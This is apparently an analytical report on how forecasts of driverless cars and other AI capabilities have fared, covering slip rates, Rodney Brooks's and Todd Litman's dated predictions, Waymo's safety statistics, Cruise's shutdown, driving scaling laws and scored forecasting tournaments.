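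In their report on this second challenge, Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde judge that the crowd did well overall. It leaned the right way from the beginning on five of the 17 questions, was still wrong at the end on only two, and corrected itself along the way on most of the rest. But some of that correction required little foresight, since anyone can lower the probability when a company has promised something by July and nothing has happened by June. The questions also all closed within about a year, whereas a city planning its roads for the 2030s needs forecasts made years ahead.

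One of the two failures was on whether Waymo would launch a driverless service open to the public before July 2018. In November 2017 the crowd put the chance at about 75%. Its forecast had fallen to 15% by early 2018, and in March the organizers resolved the question Yes. The final forecast of 15% scored 0.72, where lower is better, and a forecast of 75% would have scored 0.06.

However, the organizers resolved the question generously. They counted a programme for selected early riders and allowed a safety operator in the car as long as that person was not in the driver's seat. The general public could not get rides without a human driver until 2020. The doubters were therefore wrong under the question's terms but right about the service most people would have had in mind. Nearly everyone had given a probability above 80% or below 20%, which suggests some of the disagreement was about what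 the question meant.

These tournaments provide modest evidence of individual skill. Three of the ten best forecasters in 2016 finished in the top ten again in 2017–18, when the questions also covered electric cars.

### How to calculate a slip rate

Musk's predicted date moved back about a year for every year that passed, a slip rate of about 1. McKinsey surveyed industry leaders in 2021, 2023 and 2025, so we can calculate the industry's slip rate too.

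McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* reports that expected dates slipped by two to three years on average between the 2021 and 2023 surveys, a slip rate of 1 to 1.5 years per year. A milestone that was five years away in 2021 was therefore five or six years away in 2023. McKinsey's *Where to next?* reports a further slip of one to two years by 2025, a rate of 0.5 to 1.

| Milestone | Date given in 2023 | Date given in 2025 | Slip rate |
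|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis at large scale | 2029 | 2030 | 0.5 |
| Level 4 city driving in private cars | 2030 | 2032 | 1.0 |
| Fully autonomous trucking is viable | 2031 | 2032 | 0.5 |

In 2025, large-scale robotaxi service was forecast to be five years away. If the forecast date keeps slipping by half a year per year, the remaining wait shrinks by only half a year each year, so the service will take ten years to arrive, in 2035.

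The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let R be the years remaining and s the slip rate. After T years the forecast date has moved back by s × T, so the event arrives when T = R + s × T, or T = R / (1 − s). With R = 5 and s = 0.5, T is 10. For trucks, with seven years remaining and the same slip rate, T is 14 and the date becomes 2039. For private cars, the milestone was seven years away in both 2023 and 2025, so s is 1 and the formula has no answer.

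The estimated arrival date is very sensitive to small errors in the slip rate, s. McKinsey's dates are whole years, so a move from 2029 to 2030 could reflect a change in opinion of anywhere from almost nothing to almost two years. The slip rate could therefore be anywhere between 0 and 1, and arrival could come any time from 2030 onwards, or never. McKinsey's two articles also give different starting points. The 2023 article gives large-scale robotaxis "by 2030", while the 2025 article gives the 2023 date as 2029. If 2030 is the correct starting point, the date didn't slip.

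For the slip rate to stay constant, respondents would also have to keep making the same mistake. They may learn from it, and their average slip did shrink between the two intervals. Some delays have causes that won't repeat, such as GM closing Cruise between the last two surveys.

Growth since 2025 is another reason to doubt the 2035 date. Goldman Sachs started from just over 1,500 robotaxis in five US cities, about the size of Waymo's fleet in May 2025, and projected 35,000 in 2030, with roughly 8% of the US ride-hailing market. Reaching that number by the end of 2030 requires growth of about 77% a year. Waymo recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June 2026, so its fleet had grown about two and a half times in 13 months. Fast growth is easier from a small base, and November's freeway ban shows how quickly a service can suffer a setback, but so far robotaxi numbers have grown faster than the projection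 requires.

The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) still gives the 2035 date some support, forecasting robotaxis "in large numbers" in 40 to 80 cities worldwide by then, mostly in China and the United States. "Large numbers" and McKinsey's "large scale" are too vague to grade, but Goldman Sachs gave a number of cars and a market share that anyone can check in 2030.

Experts have both postponed and lowered their expectations for private cars. In 2023, 52% of respondents to McKinsey's survey thought the mass market would move to Level 3 or higher. In 2025, only 39% thought so, and 49% expected the mass market to center on driver assistance in 2035.

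### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

On January 1, 2018, when company optimism about self-driving was near its height, Rodney Brooks published a list of predictions with dates and promised to review them every year until 2050, which made his forecasts easier to check than most.

Most of his dates are of the form "no earlier than", so those predictions can be wrong only if the event happens sooner. A prediction that something won't happen before 2028 is correct if it happens in 2028, in 2060 or never. Grading him strictly therefore means checking for events that happened before his dates.

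| What Brooks predicted | No earlier than | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limited hours | 2021 | Waymo opened driverless rides near Phoenix in 2020 |
| A wider service in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Waymo passed ten in 2026 |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo is in 13 to 15 |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off, even in a limited part of a major city | 2032 | Waymo offered something very similar in San Francisco in 2024 |
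| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027 (and by 2031) | None has |

The ten-city prediction was good, and far from obvious in 2018, when GM was planning fleets in several cities for the following year. The first prediction in the table is borderline, since it depends on whether the suburbs of Phoenix count as a major city. The last prediction will probably turn out too optimistic, as Brooks admits.

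Brooks's prediction for 2032 was much too slow. He wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco came "8 years earlier than I predicted", but he won't mark the prediction as a failure, partly because Waymo doesn't let riders choose exactly where to get in and out. After two dozen rides in 2025, he complained that the cars rarely dropped him at his door. His larger objection is that people still help the cars.

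### Does remote help count?

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) describes three groups of people who support Waymo's cars. Customer agents talk to passengers, a separate team can send the cars commands, such as telling one to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers fix physical problems, such as a door that a passenger left open. Brooks argues that companies had promised cars that drive themselves, and that a car that sometimes needs a person's advice is a lesser achievement, even if passengers can't tell the difference.

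His best example is the power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. Waymo's cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent staff a request to confirm. They passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Waiting cars blocked intersections, and Waymo paused the service.

Brooks's argument about cost and scale is strong. A driverless taxi saves money by not employing a driver, and the saving shrinks if a larger fleet needs many more helpers. Brooks therefore expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether the business is profitable. Waymo doesn't publish that rate, and Brooks says only that people believe it is one intervention every few miles.

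The argument is less convincing as a defense of the 2032 date. Brooks's 2018 wording didn't mention remote staff, and the SAE committee's chair would still put a car with remote help at Level 4. Brooks has also applied the rule unevenly. In mid-2026 he decided that services with remote help would count toward his 50-city prediction, because the world had "changed out from under me", but he left the 2032 prediction open. If remote help counts for both, the 50-city prediction will probably hold and the 2032 date was eight years too late.

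Even the 50-city prediction is less secure than he suggested. He reasoned that Waymo would double its cities in 2026 and couldn't then quintuple them in 2027. But Waymo started 2026 in five cities and had 13 to 15 by November. The same growth rate in 2027 would take it to between 34 and 45 cities, still short of 50.

Brooks was also too pessimistic about Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that the Cybercab, its taxi without a steering wheel, was "years away from any realistic deployment". It was carrying the public in Austin by September. The fleet is small, so he could still say that this isn't realistic deployment, but he didn't specify beforehand how many cars would count.

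### Todd Litman's successive editions

Todd Litman, founder of the Victoria Transport Policy Institute in Canada, has been revising his forecasts of autonomous vehicles since 2013. He is mainly interested in when the vehicles will be common enough to change roads, parking and public transport. He bases his dates on how slowly earlier car technologies spread. Automatic transmissions, for instance, took about 50 years to saturate the market.

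In *Ready or waiting?*, Litman (2014) assumed for the sake of argument that fully autonomous cars would go on sale around 2020, and expected them to make up about half of new car sales in the 2040s. He warned that technical problems might delay the first sales until the 2030s or 2040s. In *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions*, Litman (2026) predicts that Level 5 cars will be on sale in some places by the late 2020s and that half of new vehicles will be autonomous by 2045.

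If "late 2020s" means 2028, his starting date moved back eight years in a little over 12, a slip rate of about 0.65. A leading sceptic was therefore working from a starting date roughly as early as the companies' dates. His forecast for when autonomous cars will make up half of new sales has hardly moved, so he now expects them to spread faster once they go on sale. The 2026 edition is inconsistent on this, because its table gives autonomous cars only 20–40% of new sales in the 2040s and doesn't reach half until the 2050s.

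Some of his dates have moved earlier. The Victoria Transport Policy Institute's *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* (2020) put most of the large effects, such as less congestion and cheap travel for people who can't drive, in the 2050s to 2060s. The 2026 edition puts them in the 2040s to 2060s.

Litman was clearly too pessimistic about self-driving taxis. In 2014 he expected autonomous vehicles to be expensive novelties through the 2020s and perhaps the 2030s, with a licensed driver at the wheel ready to intervene. By 2020 Waymo was carrying the public with nobody at the wheel. The consultant Jack Opiola, one of the specialists quoted alongside Litman, was far more wrong: he said that cars able to drive themselves through busy city centers while the driver read a newspaper would not come "in our lifetimes".

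Litman's method helps explain the mistake. He based his forecast on how slowly households replace their cars, which is a good reason to expect private cars to change slowly. He calculated that almost every vehicle built after 2035 would have to be autonomous for most travel to be autonomous by 2045. But a taxi company buys its own fleet, so it can start in one city with a few hundred cars without waiting for households to replace theirs.

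## Why did driving take so long after the first convincing demonstrations?

A taxi company can introduce driverless cars without waiting for households to replace theirs, but much of the delay came from making the cars reliable enough to run safely with nobody at the wheel. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015, with trained staff ready to take over. The general public couldn't take driverless rides until 2020, and then only near Phoenix. Running a safe service demands far higher reliability than completing a drive, so someone who watched a test car cross a city could reasonably have underestimated how much work remained.

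### From one failure in 1,000 miles to human safety

Suppose a car makes one serious mistake every 1,000 miles on average. Its chance of completing a drive of d miles without one is (1 − 1/1,000)^d, which is 99% for a ten-mile drive and about 90% for a 100-mile drive. A company filming a demonstration can also try again if the first drive goes badly. But a fleet of these cars driving a million miles a week would make about 1,000 serious mistakes a week.

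Human drivers do much better. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, gives the American rates in the second column below. The last column shows how many tenfold cuts in its failure rate the car would need to match human drivers.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Average miles between events | Tenfold improvements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 526,000 | 2.7 |
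| Reported injury | 77 | 1.3 million | 3.1 |
| Death | 1.09 | 92 million | 5.0 |

The comparison is rough, because most mistakes don't end in a crash. If one in 100 did, the car would crash every 100,000 miles, which is still about five times the rate of reported crashes for human drivers.

If the failure rate halved every year, each tenfold improvement would take 3.3 years. The car would need nine years to get from one failure in 1,000 miles to one in 526,000, and more than 16 years to reach one in 92 million. Films of the ten-mile drive would look much the same throughout, because the car's chance of completing it would rise only from 99% to almost 100%.

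### Why the last failures are slow to fix

Engineers can fix common failures quickly because they see them every day. The remaining failures come from rarer situations, which give a network few examples to learn from. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour covers about 22 million miles a year. It would encounter a situation that occurs once in a million miles about 22 times a year, but one that occurs once in 100 million miles only about every four and a half years.

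Reliability engineers often describe this kind of progress with a power law. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (Perrone, 2024) uses a version in which the failure rate is proportional to t^(−β), where t is the number of test miles so far and β measures how quickly the system improves with testing. Cutting the failure rate tenfold then requires multiplying the test miles by 10^(1/β), which is 100 when β is 0.5 and about 2,150 when β is 0.3.

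For example, if β is 0.5 and a company needed a million miles to reach one failure in 1,000 miles, it would need 100 million miles to reach one in 10,000 and 10 billion to reach one in 100,000. Perrone, who runs a self-driving company, assumed his values of β rather than measuring them on a fleet, so the formula is a poor basis for predicting a date. But it does show how each tenfold improvement in safety can require far more driving than the last.

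Companies can build rare situations in simulation or search their recordings for them, rather than wait for them to turn up on the road. *ONE-Drive*, a 2024 study summarized in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), found that adding rare scenarios to the training data helped more than adding randomly chosen ones. Companies can also limit where their cars drive, so that the cars never meet some of these situations.

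### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

Proving that a car is safe can take longer than making it safe. Suppose an event, such as a fatal crash, happens at a rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)^n, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. After n miles with no events, the 95% upper bound on r is the rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn ≈ 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n.

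A flawless 100-mile demonstration shows, with 95% confidence, only that the car fails less than once every 33 miles. Google's cars had no fatal crashes in their 1.3 million miles, but that record was compatible with a death rate more than 200 times that of human drivers, even before accounting for the help of the staff on board.

For deaths, the human rate is 1.09 per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles, the best-known result in Kalra and Paddock's report. They calculated that 100 cars driving continuously would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The figure assumes that nobody dies, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million miles.

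They also asked how far the cars would have to drive to answer harder questions, all at 95% confidence.

| What the driving must establish | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, given no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
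| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figures in the last row give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A bigger improvement or a change in a more common type of crash would be detectable sooner.

No company waited for proof about deaths before it launched. Waymo drove only about 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020, the year it opened those rides to the public, so it had to rely on other evidence, such as supervised testing and simulation. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The need for proof can't explain the whole wait for the first service, but it gave companies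 a good reason to expand slowly afterwards.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo has now driven far enough to compare itself with human drivers on most kinds of crash. In September 2026 it announced results for about 271 million driverless miles, driven up to the end of June in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
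|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first row represents about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

Waymo counts its cars' crashes regardless of fault, using the reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. It calculates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and miles driven in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for crashes with any injury, because drivers don't report about 32% of them to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the correction accounts for little of Waymo's advantage.

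One obvious objection is that Waymo is evaluating its own safety. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defends the results but quotes an interviewee who admits they would be "more credible" from someone else. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, has since published its own analysis, *Rise of the machines*. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of automated-vehicle crashes from mid-2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. On this measure, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers in the same areas.

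IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an injury crash rate 81% lower than that of human drivers, close to Waymo's own figure. For all crashes, Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, it was 4% higher. The study is good evidence that the safety advantage is real, but it covers only about 50 million miles and 64 driverless crashes, and it depends on Waymo's mileage figures and on subjective judgments about which crashes to count.

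Other drivers seem to cause most of Waymo's serious crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were usually too cautious, such as by stopping in a freeway lane. The review relied on Waymo's descriptions of the crashes.

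The critics have a stronger case about deaths. Human drivers at the national rate would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a perfect record would barely establish an improvement. Waymo says it has too few miles to test for one. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New Republic (*Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*) that the company would need a billion miles. He added that most of its miles come from places with relatively good driving conditions. The figures include no freeways and almost no snow, so they are weak evidence of how safe the same cars would be in a Minnesota winter.

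A group called Impact NYC claimed that Waymo's cars have a higher rate of serious or fatal crashes than New York's taxis and other for-hire cars. Miller (2026) rejects this claim. Waymo has no driverless service in New York, so any such comparison must also account for large differences between cities.

Nobody can do a similar analysis for Waymo's competitors, because they have to report crashes but not miles. *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (Axios, 2026) notes that only Waymo volunteers the mileage data that researchers need. Tesla had driven about 380,000 miles with no supervisor in the car by mid-2026. Even if it had never crashed in those miles, the 3/n rule would show only that its crash rate is below one per 127,000 miles, which is about four times the human rate for reported crashes.

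### Why disengagement reports mislead

Before driverless fleets had driven enough miles for crash statistics, journalists and investors often ranked companies by their disengagements. A disengagement happens when a human takes over from the driving system or the system hands over control. For years, California has required companies that test with safety drivers to report how many disengagements they had and how many miles they drove.

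Miles per disengagement depends heavily on how a company tests. A company that practises on quiet suburban streets will have fewer disengagements per mile than one that seeks out roadworks and school traffic, even if its software is worse. Companies also have some freedom to decide which takeovers were necessary for safety. A cautious test driver who takes over early makes the software look worse, although the car might have coped. Engineers have to simulate what the car would have done next to find out.

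Ranking companies by miles per disengagement can be badly misleading. For 2022, GM's Cruise reported about 96,000 miles per disengagement and Waymo about 17,000, but Cruise's service collapsed the following year.

The statistic also becomes less useful as a company expands its paid driverless service, because these reports cover only testing. They also don't count it as a disengagement when a Waymo stops to get advice from remote staff. Trends in takeovers, such as the one that the AI evaluator METR has fitted for Tesla's system, need careful interpretation because a change in routes or drivers can look like a change in the software.

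### Maps and lasers, or cameras alone

Waymo and Tesla tried to reach driverless operation in different ways. Waymo maps an area in detail before it offers rides there, and its cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. If glare blinds a camera, another sensor may still detect a pedestrian. Tesla relies on cameras and a neural network that it intends to work on any road, including roads it hasn't mapped.

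Each approach made business sense. According to The New Republic, a lidar sensor cost more than $50,000 a decade ago, too much for a family car. Tesla could put cameras in every car it sold, collect video from its customers, and hope to turn all the cars into taxis with a software update. Waymo accepted expensive cars because a taxi can earn money all day. The cheapest lidar sensors now cost about $200, which weakens the original cost argument for leaving them out. However, the full set of sensors and other hardware on Waymo's newest vehicles still costs an estimated $20,000.

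Waymo's approach let it start early, but it then grew slowly for a long time. After Phoenix, it added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and began a limited service in Austin in 2024. Growth within each city was also slow at first. In San Francisco, Waymo drove 70,000 driverless miles in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024, according to the company's figures in Teoh and colleagues.

By 2026 Waymo could prepare several cities at once, but each still took months. In Dallas, it began carrying invited riders in February and opened to everyone in August. In July, it announced that it would soon start driverless operation in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, at first only for employees. Adding roads within a city is a separate job, and that progress can be reversed. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in November 2026, a year after opening them to the public.

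Tesla's approach delayed its first driverless ride but could allow much faster growth afterwards. A system that has to work everywhere needs a supervisor until it can handle the rare situations of every town and climate. Tesla could therefore sell driver assistance across the country for years while it kept pushing back its date for unsupervised driving. It began to remove safety operators only after it, too, had limited its taxis to parts of a few cities.

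This suggests that the limits on where the cars drove affected the schedule more than the choice of sensors did. The evidence is weak, because the companies also differ in their maps, software and willingness to take risks, and nobody has run the same service with and without lidar. Tesla's cameras may still prove sufficient, but Tesla has driven too few unsupervised miles to show whether they are as safe as Waymo's mix of sensors.

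### How one crash ended Cruise's service

On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually safe after a collision, but the software hadn't detected that someone was under the car. That situation is so rare that ordinary test driving might never have produced it.

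Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Regulators said Cruise had not initially shown them the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operation nationwide and recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned. The company later resumed some testing with human drivers, but GM closed it before it offered public driverless rides again.

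Teoh and colleagues say this crash and the one in 2018, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, were enough to shut down both programmes. That may overstate the crashes' role, since robotaxis were losing a great deal of money and Ford abandoned its own effort without a comparable accident. Cruise's dealings with regulators also seem to have turned a terrible crash into a crisis of trust. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* notes that Waymo itself reported the collision. Federal authorities opened investigations, but the service continued.

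A forecast for a single company should allow for this kind of setback. For illustration, a programme with a 10% chance of being stopped each year has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of lasting five years. A launch date that assumes steady progress leaves out the 41% chance that the programme is stopped. The risk matters less for a forecast that at least one company will reach a milestone, since others may keep expanding, as Waymo did after Cruise stopped.

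### Do driving models improve predictably?

If failures fell at a known rate as companies added data and computing power, forecasters could at least estimate how much more training a car needed. Researchers have found such a pattern in language models, whose average error follows a power law, and some have looked for one in driving.

The largest of these studies is Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 84 models on up to 447,000 hours of human driving to predict how the car and the road users around it would move over the next 11 seconds. Prediction error fell roughly as a power law as training compute increased. When the researchers let the models drive in simulation, failures fell in a similar way.

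This is encouraging, but it doesn't give a date for safe driving. The researchers counted a simulated drive as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had, so the failure rate isn't a crash rate. The curves also flattened toward a floor that more computing power might not remove. The floor could come from a real limit on how well anyone can predict traffic, or from the limited data. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that establishing a power law for some of their measures would take a much wider range of computing power. Their 5.6 million miles of recordings would also contain only about six examples of a situation that occurs once in a million miles.

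A study by the chipmaker NVIDIA was less encouraging. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained networks to turn camera images directly into a planned path, using between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. They estimated that reducing the final prediction error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, and that a 5% reduction would take 273,000, or 33 times all the data they had. These estimates are probably too low, because the curve, when fitted to smaller datasets, predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error that actually took 8,192. But a larger network reached the same error with only about 3,000 hours, so the amount of data needed also depends on the network's design.

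When the NVIDIA networks drove in simulation, more training data stopped helping much earlier. On highways with little traffic, the average distance before the car left the road stopped improving after 256 hours of data, at around one kilometer. Predicting the next few seconds of a human's drive is easier than driving, because in a prediction test the car always starts from where the human put it. When the network drives, a small steering error can take it somewhere no human driver went in the training data, and its next decision may be worse. Naumann and colleagues suggest training on recoveries from such errors.

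The two studies could both be right, because Waymo's models received the positions of nearby road users from a separate system, while NVIDIA's had to interpret images from a simulator that may not have looked enough like a real road. The type of planner may matter too. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) compared planners that output a single path with diffusion planners, which start from random noise and refine it into a path. In simulation, the single-path planners improved more slowly after about 8,000 training scenes. The diffusion planners did worse with little data but kept improving steadily up to the largest dataset tested. Forecasters who extrapolated from the single-path planners would have expected a slowdown that the diffusion planners avoided.

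## How well have forecasts of other learned capabilities performed?

Forecasts of other learned capabilities have been wrong in both directions. The dates forecasters predicted were much too late for mathematics, but too early for video games, laundry-folding robots and a well-known programming test. In 2022, most forecasters also underestimated language models. Scored records are better evidence than famous misses, because the forecasters committed to their predictions beforehand and somebody later checked the successes as well as the failures.

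### How good was the 2016 survey?

The machine-learning researchers who gave truck driving a 50% chance of being automated by 2027 also made forecasts for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school essay. They estimated how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-funded labs could automate it in less than a year if it chose to.

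Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, graded the answers six and a half years after the survey. He judged that AI had achieved ten of the 32 tasks. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine within 5.5 years, a cutoff he chose to allow for the lab's year of work.

This version of his article gives the researchers a Brier score of 0.19, but Levermore (2023) also published a version that gives 0.21. His scoring rule is simple enough to check. If the researchers gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he counts their forecast for 5.5 years as 10%. He also rounds anything lower up to 10%. Applying the rule to his list of tasks gives these totals:

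| Probability under the rule | Tasks achieved | Tasks not achieved | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 18 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 3 | 4 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The sum is 6.80, and dividing it by 32 gives 0.21. If one of the six achieved tasks in the first row had counted as not achieved, the sum would have been 6.00 and the score 0.19. A changed verdict on one task would therefore account for the difference, though Levermore doesn't explain it and both versions say that ten tasks were achieved.

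A score of 0.21 is only slightly better than the 0.22 that someone would have scored by giving every task the same 28% chance, which amounts to expecting nine successes. But the researchers did have some idea which tasks would come first. Shuffling their forecasts among the tasks at random would give about 0.27 on average, and Levermore's rounding makes their real forecasts look worse than they were. He also found that their score would have been worse if all their dates had been 1.5 times further away or 1.5 times closer.

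In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared what had happened by 2023 with the dates by which the same researchers had given each milestone a 50% chance of being reached. Six milestones came earlier than those dates, and six came later or still hadn't come.

The survey's organizers repeated it in summer 2022 with the same wording but mostly new respondents, and the forecasts were far less accurate. Nine milestones arrived before the researchers' 50% dates and none arrived after. The researchers didn't expect an AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, although a program called Pluribus had already beaten a former champion in 2019. Three months after the survey, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which met five milestones that the researchers had placed four to ten years away.

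In the six years between the two surveys, the predicted dates slipped by a median of three years, a slip rate of 0.5. Alexander suspects that many researchers named a delay that sounded reasonable, regardless of when they were asked. This habit would make the 2016 forecasts look accurate and the 2022 forecasts look poor, so the good result in 2016 may be partly luck.

Mathematics was the main exception to the trend of forecast dates moving later. In 2016 the researchers gave AI a 50% chance of proving new theorems publishable in top journals by 2066. By 2022 they had moved that date up to 2037. AI met the standard no later than 2026, when it solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

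### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in those subjects, and others were superforecasters, people who had been exceptionally accurate in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers their forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Another 134 questions remained open.

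Both groups did badly on the four AI results below. Three of the results are scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI systems. The probabilities come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
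| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, for Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84 on this question. Guessing 50% would have scored 0.25.

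It is fairer to treat these four failures as one large surprise, because general improvements in language models helped with all four. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities would give the combined result a chance of about one in 32,000, but that calculation assumes the failures were independent.

Forecasters in the same tournament made the opposite error on climate technology, overestimating progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes, so the experts' median forecast was 60 times the actual figure.

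The domain experts therefore expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the experts' better AI forecasts may reflect general optimism about technology more than special insight.

Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but still didn't beat trend extrapolation. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favored the simple rules.

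Crowds can beat trend projections on other questions. *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results*, from Georgetown University's CSET, reports that a crowd beat projections on 50% of metrics, lost on 19% and roughly tied on the rest. The metrics included trade between the United States and China in 2020, a year when forecasters had good reason to expect a break from the past. A crowd is more useful when it knows about something that the historical data can't reflect.

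### The forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, forecasters had seen several years of rapid AI progress, and their next set of benchmark forecasts was much better. AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Epoch AI, a research group, compared the median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
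|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
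| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model during the forecasting period, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it, so the errors largely cancelled in the combined figure.

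The forecasters also judged their uncertainty about benchmarks reasonably well. Some gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of those ranges contained it, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did.

Part of the revenue error came from the survey itself. Its $4.7 billion starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the three companies' combined rate was about $6.4 billion by the end of the year. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, which was still far too low because revenue grew almost fivefold.

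AI Digest recruited these respondents mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. They still underestimated how much customers would pay for AI within a year. But they overestimated how much the public would worry about AI, so the revenue result doesn't mean that forecasters underestimate all of AI's effects on society.

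*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI development reaching superintelligence in about two and a half years. The project included dated figures so that it could check the scenario later. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

At that pace, developments that the scenario fits into one year take about 18 months. Events advance only 0.65 years through the scenario each calendar year, so the remaining dates move back by 0.35 years, a slip rate of 0.35. Musk's slip rate was much higher, at about 1, but the 0.35 estimate covers less than a year.

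The 65% figure depends on how the writers combined their predictions. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%. They graded their own predictions but published the individual results.

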